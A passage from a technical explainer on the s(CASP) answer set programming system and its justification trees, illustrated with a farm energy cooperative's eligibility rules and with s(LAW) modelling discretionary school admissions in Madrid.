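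s(CASP) obviously can't try every number. It runs the condition with the variable free and looks at which values the answer covers. If the answer covers all of them, the job is done. Otherwise s(CASP) runs the condition again for the values that remain. If C is the range it still has to cover and A is the range covered by the latest answer, the next range is C ∧ ¬A. The quantifier succeeds when nothing remains, and it fails when the condition has no answer for some remaining values.

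### Why Bea's farm gets none

The query `?- gets_energy(bea).` starts like Ana's. Bea's farm is a member, but the comparison 1500 ≥ 1600 is false. The records contain no other wage for her and the program has no other rule about fair pay, so the query fails and s(CASP) has no successful proof to show her.

To obtain a reason, someone has to enter the opposite query, `?- not gets_energy(bea).` As Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, explain, the proof of the negated query is the justification for a refusal. It runs as follows:

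1. The rule for non-members doesn't apply, because it would require Bea's farm to be different from itself.
2. The rule for members that don't pay fairly might apply. `member(bea)` is a fact, which leaves `not pays_fairly(bea)`. s(CASP) has to prove this for every W and O.
3. `not wage(bea, W)` holds for every W except 1500, whatever O may be.
4. For W = 1500, `not output(bea, O)` holds for every O except 4000.
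5. For W = 1500 and O = 4000, the comparison 1500 < 1600 holds. No pair of amounts remains, so the query succeeds.

A treasurer would give only the last of these steps as the reason. The two before it show that the records contain no other wage or output that could have helped her.

This proof also distinguishes low pay from a missing record. If a clerk had forgotten to enter Bea's wage, `not wage(bea, W)` would hold for every W, and the proof would end there without comparing a wage with the threshold. The decision would be the same, but Bea would know to send in her payroll instead of raising her wages.

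### Statements that depend on themselves

Rules can lead from a statement back to itself. To avoid looping forever, s(CASP) keeps a list of the goals it is working on and checks each new goal against that list. If a goal comes up again, the result depends on the number of negations between the two occurrences. A few badly drafted rules for the cooperative show the possible results.

Suppose the members decide that a farm should sit out a month after receiving energy, and someone writes:

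```
suspended(F) :- gets_energy(F).
```

The rule "A farm is suspended if it gets energy" doesn't mention months. To get energy, Ana must not be suspended, and to avoid suspension, she must not get energy. One negation separates the two occurrences of `gets_energy(ana)`, so it could be true only if it were false. This is an odd loop. Whenever the number of negations is odd, s(CASP) drops that line of proof and backtracks.

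Now suppose the rule says instead:

```
suspended(F) :- not gets_energy(F).
```

Suppose the program includes the rule "A farm is suspended if it doesn't get energy." Ana gets energy if she is not suspended, and she is not suspended if she gets energy. This is an even loop because it contains two negations. The program has one answer set in which Ana gets energy and another in which she is suspended. When the query is whether Ana gets energy, s(CASP) reaches the same goal again and accepts it as an assumption, so the query succeeds. The opposite query also succeeds, as with the donkey that could be either sold or kept, so a member who finds such an assumption in a justification should run both queries.

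Some loops contain no negation. Under the rule `member(F) :- sponsors(G, F), member(G).`, a farm becomes a member if another member sponsors it. If two newcomers sponsor only each other, s(CASP) returns to its starting goal and treats it as failed, so neither newcomer becomes a member. This agrees with the definition of an answer set, in which statements cannot support themselves.

### Global constraints and partial answer sets

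An organisation may also want to rule out certain combinations. For example, the cooperative could add:

```
:- gets_energy(F), sells_energy(F).
```

The compiler turns the rule "No farm may both get surplus energy and sell energy" into a check that, for every farm F, at least one of the two conditions fails. It adds a similar check for any rule that could form an odd loop. For a rule of the form `r :- q, not r.`, every answer must satisfy ¬q ∨ r, so either q is false or some other rule establishes r.

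s(CASP) carries out these checks after every query, even if the query has nothing to do with them. The badly drafted rule about sitting out a month would therefore block every answer, including the refusal of Bea's farm, because the program as a whole has no answer set. A programmer can switch the checks off to look for the mistake. But s(CASP) may then return a proof that belongs to no answer set, and nobody should accept it as a justification.

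When the query and the checks have both succeeded, s(CASP) returns a partial answer set. Marple and colleagues define this as a set of statements that is certain to be a subset of some answer set. It includes only what the proof needed, and it also lists the negated statements. For Ana's query it is:

```
{ gets_energy(ana), member(ana), pays_fairly(ana), wage(ana, 1800),
  output(ana, 4000), not suspended(ana), not unpaid_fees(ana) }
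```

"Ana's farm gets energy. It is a member and pays fairly, with a wage of 1,800 and an output of 4,000, and it is not suspended and has no unpaid fees." The set contains nothing about Bea. Several partial answer sets can belong to the same full answer set. For example, the query `?- member(F).` returns Ana and then Bea, each with her own partial set, although the program has only one answer set.

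The guarantee assumes that the world contains infinitely many things that the program doesn't name. The 2018 paper by Arias and colleagues includes a program in which John is married and a constraint forbids anyone to be unmarried. This program has no answer set, because it gives no evidence that everybody else is married. If the cooperative wrote `:- not member(F).` to make sure that every farm on file is a member, it would get no answers. It would have to write `:- wage(F, W), not member(F).`, which applies only to farms with a recorded wage.

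### Bob at the opera

The difference between the two methods is easy to see in a small example from *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*:

```
opera(D) :- not home(D).
home(D)  :- not opera(D).
home(monday).
```

"Bob goes to the opera on any day when he doesn't stay at home, and stays at home on any day when he doesn't go to the opera. On Monday he stays at home."

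For the query `?- opera(D).`, s(CASP) has to prove `not home(D)`, so both the rule and the fact that could put Bob at home must fail. The rule fails if `opera(D)` holds, which is the goal that s(CASP) started with. Because two negations lie between the original goal and its recurrence, s(CASP) assumes that it holds. The fact about Monday fails if D is not Monday. s(CASP) therefore returns one partial answer set with the constraint D ≠ monday, which means that Bob may go on any other day.

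To run the same program in clingo, the researchers had to add a list of the seven days. clingo returned 64 answer sets, because Bob has two options on each of the six days other than Monday, and 2⁶ = 64. When they asked only about Tuesday, it still returned 32, because the other five days still had two options each. xclingo, which explains clingo's answer sets, took ten times as long as s(CASP) because it had to process every set.

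The comparison is a little unfair to clingo, which can stop after the first answer set if someone only wants to know whether Bob could go on Tuesday. But that answer set would be a plan for the whole week, and the reader would have to find the part that answers the question.

The researchers then added a friend who visits with her baby on Tuesday, and a constraint that Bob doesn't go to the opera on a day when the baby is there. s(CASP) now returned D ≠ monday and D ≠ tuesday. The restriction on Tuesday came from the final check. The constraint always holds on other days because the baby isn't there, but on Tuesday it holds only if Bob is not at the opera.

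Another test used a larger program, which recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes about 80 pages of rules. The task was to explain why it had chosen a certain drug for a patient. The program had 1,024 answer sets, because many treatments unrelated to the question could be either included or left out. xclingo needed 1 minute 53 seconds to justify the chosen and discarded treatments, while s(CASP) needed 0.35 seconds for its single partial answer set. Recording the justification slowed s(CASP) by at most 15%.

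### Limits of speed and termination

These examples suit s(CASP) because each question concerns only a small part of the program. The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, also suits it. With nine discs, Arias and colleagues measured 5.2 seconds for s(CASP) and 191 seconds for clingo's standard method. However, the s(CASP) program followed the well-known procedure for solving the puzzle, while clingo had to search for a solution.

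Problems that require searching through many combinations are much harder for s(CASP), and its developers say it is slower overall than other answer set systems. In the queens puzzle, the aim is to place chess queens on a board so that none attacks another. On a six-by-six board, the standard version of s(CASP) took almost 23 minutes. It filled the board before checking the constraints and discarded 46,652 complete candidates while finding four solutions.

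In their 2021 paper on consistency checking, Arias and colleagues tried checking constraints earlier. Before their version of s(CASP) adds a statement to a candidate, it tests whether the statement would violate a constraint. The table shows how long the two versions took. The round trips in the table are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start.

| Problem | Checks at the end | Early checks |
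|---|---|---|
| Round trips, 4 points | 12.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Round trips, 7 points | 134.5 s | 3.2 s |
| 4 queens | 8.1 s | 1.9 s |
| 5 queens | 92.8 s | 18.8 s |
| 6 queens | 1,362.8 s | 15.0 s |

Fifteen seconds is still slow for the six-queens puzzle. The early checks also cover only statements without free variables, so s(CASP) has to repeat the full check at the end.

This makes little difference to a cooperative that wants to know whether each farm qualifies. If it wanted the program to choose which farms should share a limited supply, under constraints on all of them together, the problem would be more like the queens, and a grounding solver would probably work better. Tudor and colleagues argue that goal-directed solvers have the advantage in reasoning with large bodies of knowledge, where grounding cannot scale. But *Autonomous Task Completion Based on Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*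 (2025), a research plan for agents that carry out everyday tasks, acknowledges that s(CASP) alone probably cannot represent a complex real environment and stay fast enough to use.

s(CASP) may also fail to finish. The rules `nat(0).` and `nat(X) :- nat(Y), X is Y+1.` define the natural numbers, so a query for all of them has infinitely many answers. By default, s(CASP) stops when a goal repeats in the same form without a negation in between. This prevents some endless runs, but it can lose solutions. Programmers can turn the safeguard off, at the risk of a program that never stops. The developers hope to solve the problem with tabling, which stores the answers to earlier goals so that the system can reuse them.

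I think the universal quantifier is a bigger concern than slow puzzles, because refusals such as Bea's depend on it. According to the tutorial by Arias and colleagues, s(CASP) had four versions of `forall` in 2021, and all of them could run for ever, give redundant answers or miss solutions. A person can check Bea's simple case by hand, but not a rule that compares several unknown amounts with one another.

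*An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (Jurjo-Rivas, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that improves this part. It analyses a program before it runs and works out which variables might be linked by constraints. s(CASP) can then treat unrelated variables separately instead of all together. In a program about water flowing from a tap, this cut the time for one query from 263 seconds to 1 second. On another query, about a light that changes over time, the existing version of `forall` gave a wrong result and the new version did not. The analysis took less than 20 milliseconds in every test.

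One graph-colouring program, however, became slower, taking 9 seconds instead of 0.8. It returned 30 answers, some of them redundant, where the existing version had returned 3. In a separate graph-colouring test, Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues used the analysis to replace general rules with the particular cases a query could need, which reduced the time from 80 seconds to 65. They also showed that the analysis can identify rules that only appear to form an odd loop, so the compiler can leave out the checks for them.

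## Turning the proof into a justification that members can check

s(CASP) finds a proof when it answers the query about Ana's farm. Printing that proof is easy, but it is harder to print it so that Ana could spot a mistake, and some mistakes can't be seen in the proof at all.

### The justification tree

A justification tree is the successful proof of a query, with each conclusion above the steps that support it. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* defines it as the ordered list of statements in that proof and in the proof of the global constraints. Negated statements also count as steps, so Ana's tree includes `not suspended(ana)` and the reason for it.

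The paper calls the tree minimal because it contains only statements needed for the query or the global constraints, but it isn't always the shortest possible tree. If Ana qualified under two rules, s(CASP) would start with whichever the programmer wrote first, even if the other led to a shorter proof. To see the other proof, a member would have to ask for another answer, which would come with its own tree.

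### From steps to sentences

s(CASP) has a stock phrase for every kind of step. The fact `member(ana)` becomes "'member' holds (for ana)". Default negation becomes "there is no evidence that", and the stronger negation with a minus sign becomes "it is not the case that". The sign `:-` turns into "because". If s(CASP) accepted a statement as an assumption, as it does in an even loop, the line begins with "it is assumed that".

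Nobody would want a letter full of "'member' holds", so programmers can write their own sentence for each predicate:

```
#pred gets_energy(F) :: '@(F:farm) gets surplus energy'.
#pred member(F)      :: '@(F:farm) is a member'.
#pred pays_fairly(F) :: '@(F:farm) pays fairly'.
#pred wage(F, W)     :: '@(F:farm) pays each worker @(W) a month'.
#pred output(F, O)   :: '@(F:farm) produces @(O) per worker a month'.
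#pred suspended(F)   :: '@(F:farm) is suspended'.
#pred unpaid_fees(F) :: '@(F:farm) has unpaid fees'.
```

For Ana, s(CASP) replaces `@(F:farm)` with "the farm ana". Her justification then reads:

```
the farm ana gets surplus energy, because
    the farm ana is a member, and
    the farm ana pays fairly, because
        the farm ana pays each worker 1800 a month, and
        the farm ana produces 4000 per worker a month.
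    there is no evidence that the farm ana is suspended, because
        there is no evidence that the farm ana has unpaid fees.
```

s(CASP) can also produce a web page on which Ana opens only the reasons she wants to see. The same templates translate the rules themselves, with "if" in place of "because", so a members' meeting could read the policy in the words that later appear in its decisions.

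The comparison that decided Ana's case is missing from her justification. s(CASP) offers three levels of detail. The short level shows only the predicates the programmer selected, and the middle level shows all the predicates the programmer defined. Only the long level includes built-in operations such as 1800 ≥ 1600, and it also prints every helper predicate the compiler generated. A separate option adds the default negations. The text above uses the middle level with negations, so Ana can read her wage and her output but not the figure 0.4.

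If the cooperative writes the figure into the template, as in "pays at least 0.4 times its output per worker", the figure will be in both the program and the template. If the members then raise the threshold to 0.5 and the programmer forgets to update the template, every justification will show 0.4 while the program applies 0.5. s(CASP) cannot detect the mismatch, because it treats a template as plain text.

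Templates can also change the meaning of a step. In the paper's example about Bob and the opera, the template for `not home(D)` reads "Bob does not stay at home", which is stronger than "there is no evidence that Bob stays at home". The difference is harmless there, but a template that turned `not unpaid_fees(ana)` into "Ana's farm has paid its fees" would hide that the program merely found no entry for unpaid fees. Refusals have a similar problem. "Pays too little" suits `not pays_fairly(F)` in Bea's case, but it would be false for a farm whose wage nobody had entered.

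All this takes little extra time. For the query about the heart-failure drug, producing plain text added 6 to 8% to the running time, and producing web pages added 12 to 15%. One query is weak evidence, but the delay would have to be much longer before the cooperative noticed it.

### One ground among several

Peter is a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid to touch his eyes. A program in the same paper advises him on treatment. Three of its rules are:

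```
laserSurgery   :- shortSighted, not tightOnMoney, not correctiveLens.
correctiveLens :- shortSighted, not laserSurgery.
tightOnMoney   :- student, not richParents.
```

"Laser surgery suits a short-sighted person who isn't short of money and isn't getting corrective lenses. Corrective lenses suit a short-sighted person who isn't having laser surgery. A student without rich parents is short of money." Other rules exclude glasses because of the sports and contact lenses because of his fear. The program recommends an intraocular lens, which a surgeon implants in the eye.

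Peter is short of money and is getting a corrective lens. Either fact is enough reason not to recommend laser surgery, but the justification mentions only the money. This is because the dual rule for the lens repeats the earlier condition, so it applies only if Peter is not short of money.

Now suppose Peter objects that his parents are rich, and the clinic corrects the record. The reason given in the justification no longer applies, but the query for an intraocular lens still succeeds. Each treatment depends on the absence of the other, so the rules form an even loop and s(CASP) can assume the lens. Peter would receive the same recommendation, with "it is assumed that" in place of his lack of money. Only the query for surgery, `?- laserSurgery.`, would show that the program now supports surgery equally well.

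Similarly, s(CASP) proves one of the cooperative's refusals by finding one failed condition in each rule that could have given the farm its energy. To reverse the refusal, the farm has to fix *every* failed condition in at least one of those rules. One failed condition per rule is therefore enough to explain a refusal, but fixing the conditions listed may not be enough to win an appeal.

A farm that underpays and also owes fees would read only about its pay. If the programmer had put the check for suspension first, it would read only about its fees. It seems wrong for the explanation a farm gets to depend on the order in which the programmer typed the conditions.

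The option of leaving out the repeated conditions makes the other grounds available, but it can produce many proofs. If three rules could have helped a farm and two conditions failed in each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 proofs of the refusal, although only six conditions failed. A plain list of the failed conditions under each rule would make a better letter. The treasurer could also correct the disputed record in a copy of the data and rerun the query before asking a member to collect evidence.

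Eiter and colleagues describe contrastive explanations, which answer questions of the form "Why this and not that?" The method searches for a similar program in which the other outcome holds, and reports the difference. In their donkey example, if a new rule bans musicians over the age of 21, the 25-year-old donkey is always sold. To explain why he isn't a musician instead, the method returns the rules that led to the sale and the ban that someone would have to lift. For Bea, the useful difference would be in her records rather than the rules, and the method allows changes to a chosen list of facts.

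### How other systems explain answer sets

s(CASP) is one of many attempts to explain answer sets. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, had already reviewed methods that used graphs of causes or arguments for and against a statement. In their 2026 survey, Eiter and colleagues list fifteen methods, not all of which have a working tool, and conclude that none fits every need. The tools disagree most about what to do with "not".

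Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020) presented xclingo in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*. xclingo never uses `not p` as a reason. They illustrate why with an electric light that has been off for 20 time steps. An explanation that included every `not p` would list every combination of actions that could have switched the light on but didn't happen. xclingo reports only that a switch was open at the start, which is all most people would want to know.

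xclingo explains only what is present in an answer set, which is a serious limitation for refusals, because Bea's refusal is the absence of `gets_energy(bea)`. To explain it, the cooperative would have to write extra rules for a predicate such as `refused(F)`, one for each ground, and keep them consistent with the real policy. However, xclingo prints alternative causes together, which s(CASP) doesn't do in a single tree. In one answer set of the circuit example, the light is off both because something broke the bulb and because the switch was open, and xclingo lists both causes.

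Leaving out the "nots" makes explanations much shorter. In the comparison on the heart-failure program, the printed part of xclingo's justification for the drug has six lines, while the s(CASP) version has 25. The extra lines cover, among other things, the lack of evidence of pregnancy or of a history of angioedema, a type of swelling. Either condition would have made the drug dangerous, so a doctor should probably read those lines first.

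*Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023) presents xASP2, a system that can explain why a statement is or isn't in an answer set. Given an answer set, it looks for the smallest group of statements that it must assume false to reconstruct the rest. On a commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts, xASP2 took about 15 seconds to explain one statement. The resulting graph had 65 nodes and used only 30 of the rules and 11 of the facts.

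The table, which follows the 2026 survey, compares three tools. A choice rule picks a permitted number of items from a list, and a disjunctive rule has a conclusion of the form "a or b".

| Tool | Gives reasons for "not" | Choice rules | Counts and sums | Disjunctive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(CASP) | yes | no | no | no |
| xclingo | no | yes | no | yes |
| xASP2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

If a bylaw limited surplus energy to ten farms, xASP2 would suit it better than s(CASP). *Witnesses for Answer Sets of Basic Logic Programs* (2025) develops the theory of step-by-step proofs for programs with such counts. But s(CASP), unlike most of the methods in the survey, can handle programs with variables. It seems the better choice for a policy of conditions and exceptions whose refusals people will contest.

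### Five things to check

A decision can be wrong even when every step of its justification follows from the program's rules. For example, if the bylaw counts free housing as part of the wage but the programmer used only the cash wage, Bea would have a good case against her refusal. It helps to separate five checks, because different people can make them and the tree helps with only some of them.

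| Check | Who can make it | What the tree contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Each step follows from the rules | Anyone who has the rules in readable form, or a checking program | The steps, in full only at the long level |
| The rules match the bylaw | Someone who knows the bylaw, together with an auditor | The conditions that mattered in this case |
| The facts match the records | The member concerned, or a clerk | A list of facts to look up |
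| Nothing relevant is missing | The member, the treasurer or an auditor, depending on what is missing | The "no evidence" lines |
| The published program is the one that ran | An auditor with access to the system | Nothing |

Bea can check with a calculator that 1,500 is less than 0.4 × 4,000. She would find it harder to check the steps showing that no other recorded wage could have helped her. A program could check them for her, but preferably not s(CASP) itself, since an error in its universal quantifier could affect both the answer and the tree. Eiter and colleagues describe how some solvers, when they report that a program has no answer set, also output a proof that others can verify. A small independent checker would verify justification trees in the same way.

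Comparing the facts with the records is the check members are best placed to make, and Bea can do it without understanding default negation.

Missing information is harder to get corrected, because the person who reads the line may not want to correct it. Ana's justification includes the line "there is no evidence that the farm ana has unpaid fees". If she does owe fees, she has little reason to point out the mistake, so the treasurer or an auditor has to look for omissions that favour the applicant. A missing rule is even harder to notice. Suppose the bylaw exempts new farms from the wage requirement. If the programmer included the exemption, Bea's refusal would contain a line such as "there is no evidence that the farm bea is new", which would prompt her to send proof. If the programmer forgot it, that line would be missing, and only someone who compared the whole program with the bylaw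 would notice.

The tree doesn't establish which program produced it. An office could publish one set of rules and run another, or edit the printout. An auditor can rerun the published program on the records from the day of the decision and compare the results. A hundred matching cases would be good evidence, but two programs may differ only in cases the auditor didn't choose. It would be safer if the system stored a digital fingerprint of the program and the records with each decision, and sent a copy to someone outside the office.

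### Who wrote the rules

The check against the bylaw depends on where the rules came from. Experts make mistakes when they write rules by hand. For example, Alviano and colleagues used a commercial program that people expected to have one answer set, but it had two. xASP2 narrowed the search for the cause from 420 rules to 30, so explanations can help programmers find errors. But someone first has to find a result surprising, and a wrong refusal that looks plausible may surprise only the person who receives it.

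Language models can now draft rules from ordinary text. Tudor and colleagues use them to translate between English and predicates, and describe the models' accuracy as high but give no error rate. In one of their chatbots, a language model also supplies facts, such as that *Titanic* is related to a Batman film because in both a hero sacrifices himself for others. That fact would appear in an s(CASP) justification in the same form as a wage from the cooperative's register, so a reader couldn't tell from the tree which came from a clerk and which from a language model.

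Researchers are working on this step. The EasyChair programme for a September 2026 conference on logic programming includes talks on small language models that write answer set programs from natural language and on benchmarking language models with answer set programming. But the cooperative could not tell from an average benchmark score whether a model had translated its own bylaws correctly. It would do better to test the draft on cases people have already decided by hand, including farms exactly at the threshold and farms with missing records.

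A language model could also rewrite the finished tree as a friendly letter, which Eiter and colleagues suggest might make technical explanations easier to understand. Unlike a template, which can describe a step badly but can't add one, a language model can add steps that aren't in the proof. Anyone who relies on such a letter should therefore get the original tree with it.

Programs can also learn rules from data. Tudor and colleagues describe FOLD, a family of algorithms that learn general rules with exceptions. Given examples of birds, a FOLD algorithm first learns that birds fly. If the examples include a penguin that doesn't, the algorithm changes the rule to "birds fly unless `ab` holds of them" and adds that `ab` holds of penguins. The name presumably stands for "abnormal" and would need replacing with a clearer word before the rule appeared in a letter. According to Tudor and colleagues,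 the learned rules are about as accurate as deep learning and completely explainable.

Learned rules are explainable in the sense that s(CASP) can print a justification tree for a decision derived from them. But members may have no bylaw to compare a learned rule with, because no meeting adopted it. If the cooperative learned its rules from ten years of decisions by a treasurer who favoured his friends, the justification might correctly derive Bea's refusal from a rule that continues the favouritism. The members would have to approve the learned rules, as they would any other policy, before a derivation from them could count as a good reason.

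### What readers do with such explanations

Few experiments have examined how well people understand explanations from logic programs. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) report one of the closest in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They gave text explanations from xclingo to 99 people, although the sizes of the four groups add up to 97. Participants saw two flowers, mushrooms or cacti of a certain kind, such as slow-growing cacti, with an explanation of why each belonged to that kind. They then classified six new specimens without explanations.

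One group received full explanations. For the others, the researchers merged details that led to the same result (two wet habitats became "water or mud"), removed details that made no difference among the specimens, or did both. People who received merged details classified more accurately than those who received full explanations, whether or not the researchers had also removed details. People who received both simplifications also answered faster than those with full explanations. The overall effect on accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and neither simplification had a significant effect on confidence.

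Participants were right about 82% of the specimens that belonged to the kind in question and 70% of those that didn't. Members may likewise find refusals harder to judge, since these also concern cases that fail to meet a set of conditions. However, the participants had only seen explanations of positive examples, so they had less practice with negative ones. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the full explanations helped.

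The simplifications may make an explanation harder to check. If every farm on file is a member, membership doesn't distinguish them, so this method would remove it from the explanation. A clerk checking each listed fact against its record would then not check membership. "Water or mud" may be easier to learn from than "mud", but someone looking up the record has to know which it was.

Explanations can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, with explanations generated from a learned logic program. Compared with people who learned without help, those given short, easily applied rules did better, and those given rules that were too complex did significantly worse. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a follow-up, adds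 that people learn only some of the rules when the description is long.

Rules were easier to apply when they gave a shortcut. For example, a player could count pairs of marks on the board instead of thinking several moves ahead. The cooperative could similarly print "the required wage is 1,600" in Bea's letter, so that she doesn't have to multiply 0.4 by 4,000.

These experiments measured whether people could learn a rule and apply it to new cases. A member who checks a refusal instead has to notice when something is wrong. To test that, researchers could give members justifications with deliberate errors, such as an incorrect wage or a forgotten exemption, and count how many they find. This would also show whether a tidy tree makes members rely on it too much, as other kinds of explanation can.

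### Claims for s(CASP) as trustworthy AI

Tudor and colleagues make much broader claims for s(CASP). They start from 16 requirements for trustworthy AI that Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus proposed in 2023, and add two more, detecting inconsistencies and considering several possible worlds. They judge that s(CASP) fully meets every requirement except analogy, which it partly meets. Two of the five authors, Arias and Gupta, helped to develop s(CASP), and most of the evidence comes from the group's own applications. The paper does not score s(CASP) and its rivals on a common test.

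s(CASP) derives its justification from the proof that produced the answer, for refusals as well as approvals, so the claim about explanation is well supported. Tudor and colleagues go too far when they also write that if a goal fails, the query for its negation must succeed. This is true for Bea. But under the badly drafted rule that suspends every farm that gets energy, the program has no answer set, so both the query and its negation fail, and s(CASP) gives no justification for either.

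They also credit s(CASP) with giving arguments for and against a decision, because it can describe several possible worlds. Peter's case suggests this is only partly right, because the tree for one world gives only one ground for each negative conclusion, and someone who wants the other arguments has to know which further queries to run.

Some of the other ratings reflect a larger system than s(CASP) alone. s(CASP) gets full marks for adapting to the user and for using natural language, but it relies on an attached language model for both. The speed rating is based on a household simulation in which extra analysis of the program often brought the time below a second. *Autonomous Task Completion Based on Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, from the same year, makes more cautious claims about speed.

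On ethics, the argument is that programmers can easily add constraints and that s(CASP) will enforce them. But it enforces them only as written. For example, a constraint against treating tenant farmers worse than landowners would not prevent a wage threshold that few tenants can meet, unless the members had thought of that and found a way to put it into a rule.

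## Rules that leave room for judgement: school places in Madrid

The cooperative's policy leaves no room for judgement, because a farm's records determine whether it qualifies. Many laws let an official choose between several lawful outcomes, or use terms that two officials might interpret differently. A team of computer scientists and lawyers, Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), tried to write such a law as a logic program in *Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act using s(LAW)*. Their framework, s(LAW), runs on s(CASP), and their example is admission to publicly funded secondary schools in the region of Madrid.

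### How the region allocates places

Families in the Madrid region choose their schools, and when a school has too few places, points determine who gets in. The table gives the points scale for 2026/27, taken from *Baremo de solicitudes para el proceso de admisión de alumnos* (Boletín Oficial de la Comunidad de Madrid, 2025), an annex in the region's official gazette.

| Type of criterion | Circumstance | Points |
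|---|---|---|
| Priority | One sibling at the school, or two or more | 15 or 30 |
| Priority | Home or a parent's workplace in the same municipality, or elsewhere in the region | 12 or 8 |
| Priority | In the city of Madrid, home or workplace in the same district | 1 extra |
| Priority | A parent receives a minimum-income benefit | 12 |
| Complementary | A parent works at the school | 10 |
| Complementary | Large family, or large family of the special category | 10 or 11 |
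| Complementary | Disability in the family | 7 |
| Complementary | The applicant or a close relative is a former pupil | 4 |
| Complementary | Multiple birth, single-parent family, foster care | 3 each |
| Complementary | Victim of gender-based violence or terrorism | 2 |
| Complementary | A circumstance chosen by the school | 3 |

Only the last line gives a school any choice. The criterion must be objective, and it may repeat another on the list. Under the Boletín Oficial de la Comunidad de Madrid's *Resolución de 26 de noviembre de 2025* (2025), the school must publish the criterion before applications open.

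Three points can change the result. Suppose Marta has a brother at the school and lives in the same town, which gives her 15 + 12 = 27 points. Pablo also lives in the town, belongs to a large family and has a mother who attended the school, so he has 12 + 10 + 4 = 26. If the school gives three points of its own to the families of former pupils, Pablo has 29 and gets the last available place instead of Marta.

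When two applicants have the same total, the one with more points for siblings goes first. If those points are also equal, proximity is compared next, and so on through all twelve headings of the scale. A random draw therefore decides only between applicants with the same points under every heading.

The draw also follows a fixed rule. Officials draw four digits in public and divide the resulting number by 10,000. If they draw 3, 7, 2 and 8, the result is 0.3728. Suppose 25 applicants are tied at one school. The region's software lists the 25 alphabetically, calculates 0.3728 × 25 + 1 = 10.32 and drops the decimals. The remaining places go to number 10 on the list, then number 11, and so on, returning to number 1 after number 25.

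### What Spanish law leaves to the official

Spanish law distinguishes regulated acts from discretionary ones. Arias and colleagues give a building licence as an example of a regulated act. Checking the plans may be complicated, but if they meet the requirements, the city council must grant the licence, even if it dislikes the project. In a discretionary act, the authority may choose among equally lawful options, but the law still determines who decides, by what procedure and for what purpose.

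When a rule leaves room for judgement, a court can still check whether the right body followed the right procedure, had the facts right and read any vague terms correctly. But it can't review why that body preferred one lawful option to another.

Arias and colleagues report that most Spanish legal scholars reject fully automated decisions where an authority exercises discretion. They therefore propose that the program checks the regulated part of the decision and works out the lawful options, and the official chooses one.

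### Five patterns for turning law into rules

s(LAW) has a pattern for each of five things that occur in legal texts. The fragments below follow the published code, with simpler names.

Requirements need nothing beyond ordinary rules. Conditions that must all hold go into one rule, and alternatives get a rule each:

```
meets_requirement(S) :- common(S), specific(S).
common(S) :- large_family(S).
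common(S) :- receives_benefits(S).
```

A student meets the requirement with one common and one specific circumstance. The common circumstances are a large family, receipt of benefits, and disability in the family. The specific ones are a sibling at the school, a parent who works there, a relative who went there, and proximity to the school.

For an exception, the pattern uses default negation:

```
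gets_place(S) :- meets_requirement(S), not exception(S).
exception(S)  :- from_non_bilingual(S), wants_bilingual(S, Year),
                 not proves_english(S, Year).
```

A student who meets the requirement gets a place unless an exception applies. One exception covers students from non-bilingual schools who want the bilingual section but can't prove they have the necessary English. They need B1, roughly intermediate, in the first two years of secondary school and B2 after that.

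A discretionary power needs a pair of rules that refer to each other:

```
gets_place(S)   :- not meets_requirement(S), counts(S, C).
counts(S, C)    :- school_criterion(S, C), purpose(C),
                   not unlawful(C), not set_aside(S, C).
set_aside(S, C) :- not counts(S, C).
```

A student who doesn't meet the requirement still gets a place if one of the school's own criteria counts in their favour. A criterion counts if the student meets it, it serves the purpose of the law, nothing shows it to be unlawful and the school doesn't set it aside. The school sets a criterion aside if it doesn't count.

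The last two rules form an even loop, like the rules about the donkey that its owner could either sell or keep. They produce one answer set in which the school uses its criterion and the student gets in, and another in which it doesn't and the student stays out. The rules don't rank these outcomes, so the official chooses between them and can see the consequences of each choice beforehand. If the criterion is unlawful, the rules exclude the first answer set.

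The same device handles an ambiguous term, as Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Administrative Discretion Using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, had already shown. A school normally counts as near if it lies in the family's educational district, but force majeure can justify sending children to another district:

```
near(S) :- same_district(S).
near(S) :- not same_district(S), force_majeure.
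force_majeure    :- not no_force_majeure.
no_force_majeure :- not force_majeure.
```

The program uses these rules: "A school is near if it is in the same district, or if it isn't but there is force majeure. There is force majeure if nothing rules it out, and something rules it out if there is none." The EU's Court of Justice defines force majeure as abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances, outside a party's control, whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided. The program does not include this definition. It allows force majeure to be either present or absent and works out the result for each case.

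The pattern for missing evidence records what the office knows to be true and what it knows to be false:

```
evidence(st04, sibling_at_school).
-evidence(st04, large_family).
```

A student's file can record that a circumstance applies ("Student 4 has a sibling at the school") or that it doesn't ("Student 4 does not belong to a large family"). If the file contains neither kind of entry for a circumstance, s(LAW) evaluates both possibilities. This is better for applicants than the cooperative's program, where a missing wage record leads to a refusal. However, the test program treats only seven circumstances this way. Disability isn't among them, so if a family forgot to send its certificate, the program would proceed as if there were no disability.

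### From evidence to justification: student 3

Arias and colleagues tested the program on six students from non-bilingual schools who want to enter the second year of a bilingual section. Student 3 belongs to a large family and has a B1 certificate, but lives in another district and has no sibling at the school.

For the query whether student 3 gets a place, s(CASP) first looks for a common circumstance and finds the large family. It then needs a specific one. The evidence rules out a sibling and the same district, which leaves the rule about force majeure. Because force majeure is part of an even loop, s(CASP) accepts it as an assumption. The certificate disposes of the exception, and the query succeeds. Shortened and lightly edited, the justification reads:

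```
student 3 may get a school place, because
    a common requirement holds, because
        student 3 belongs to a large family.
    a specific requirement holds, because
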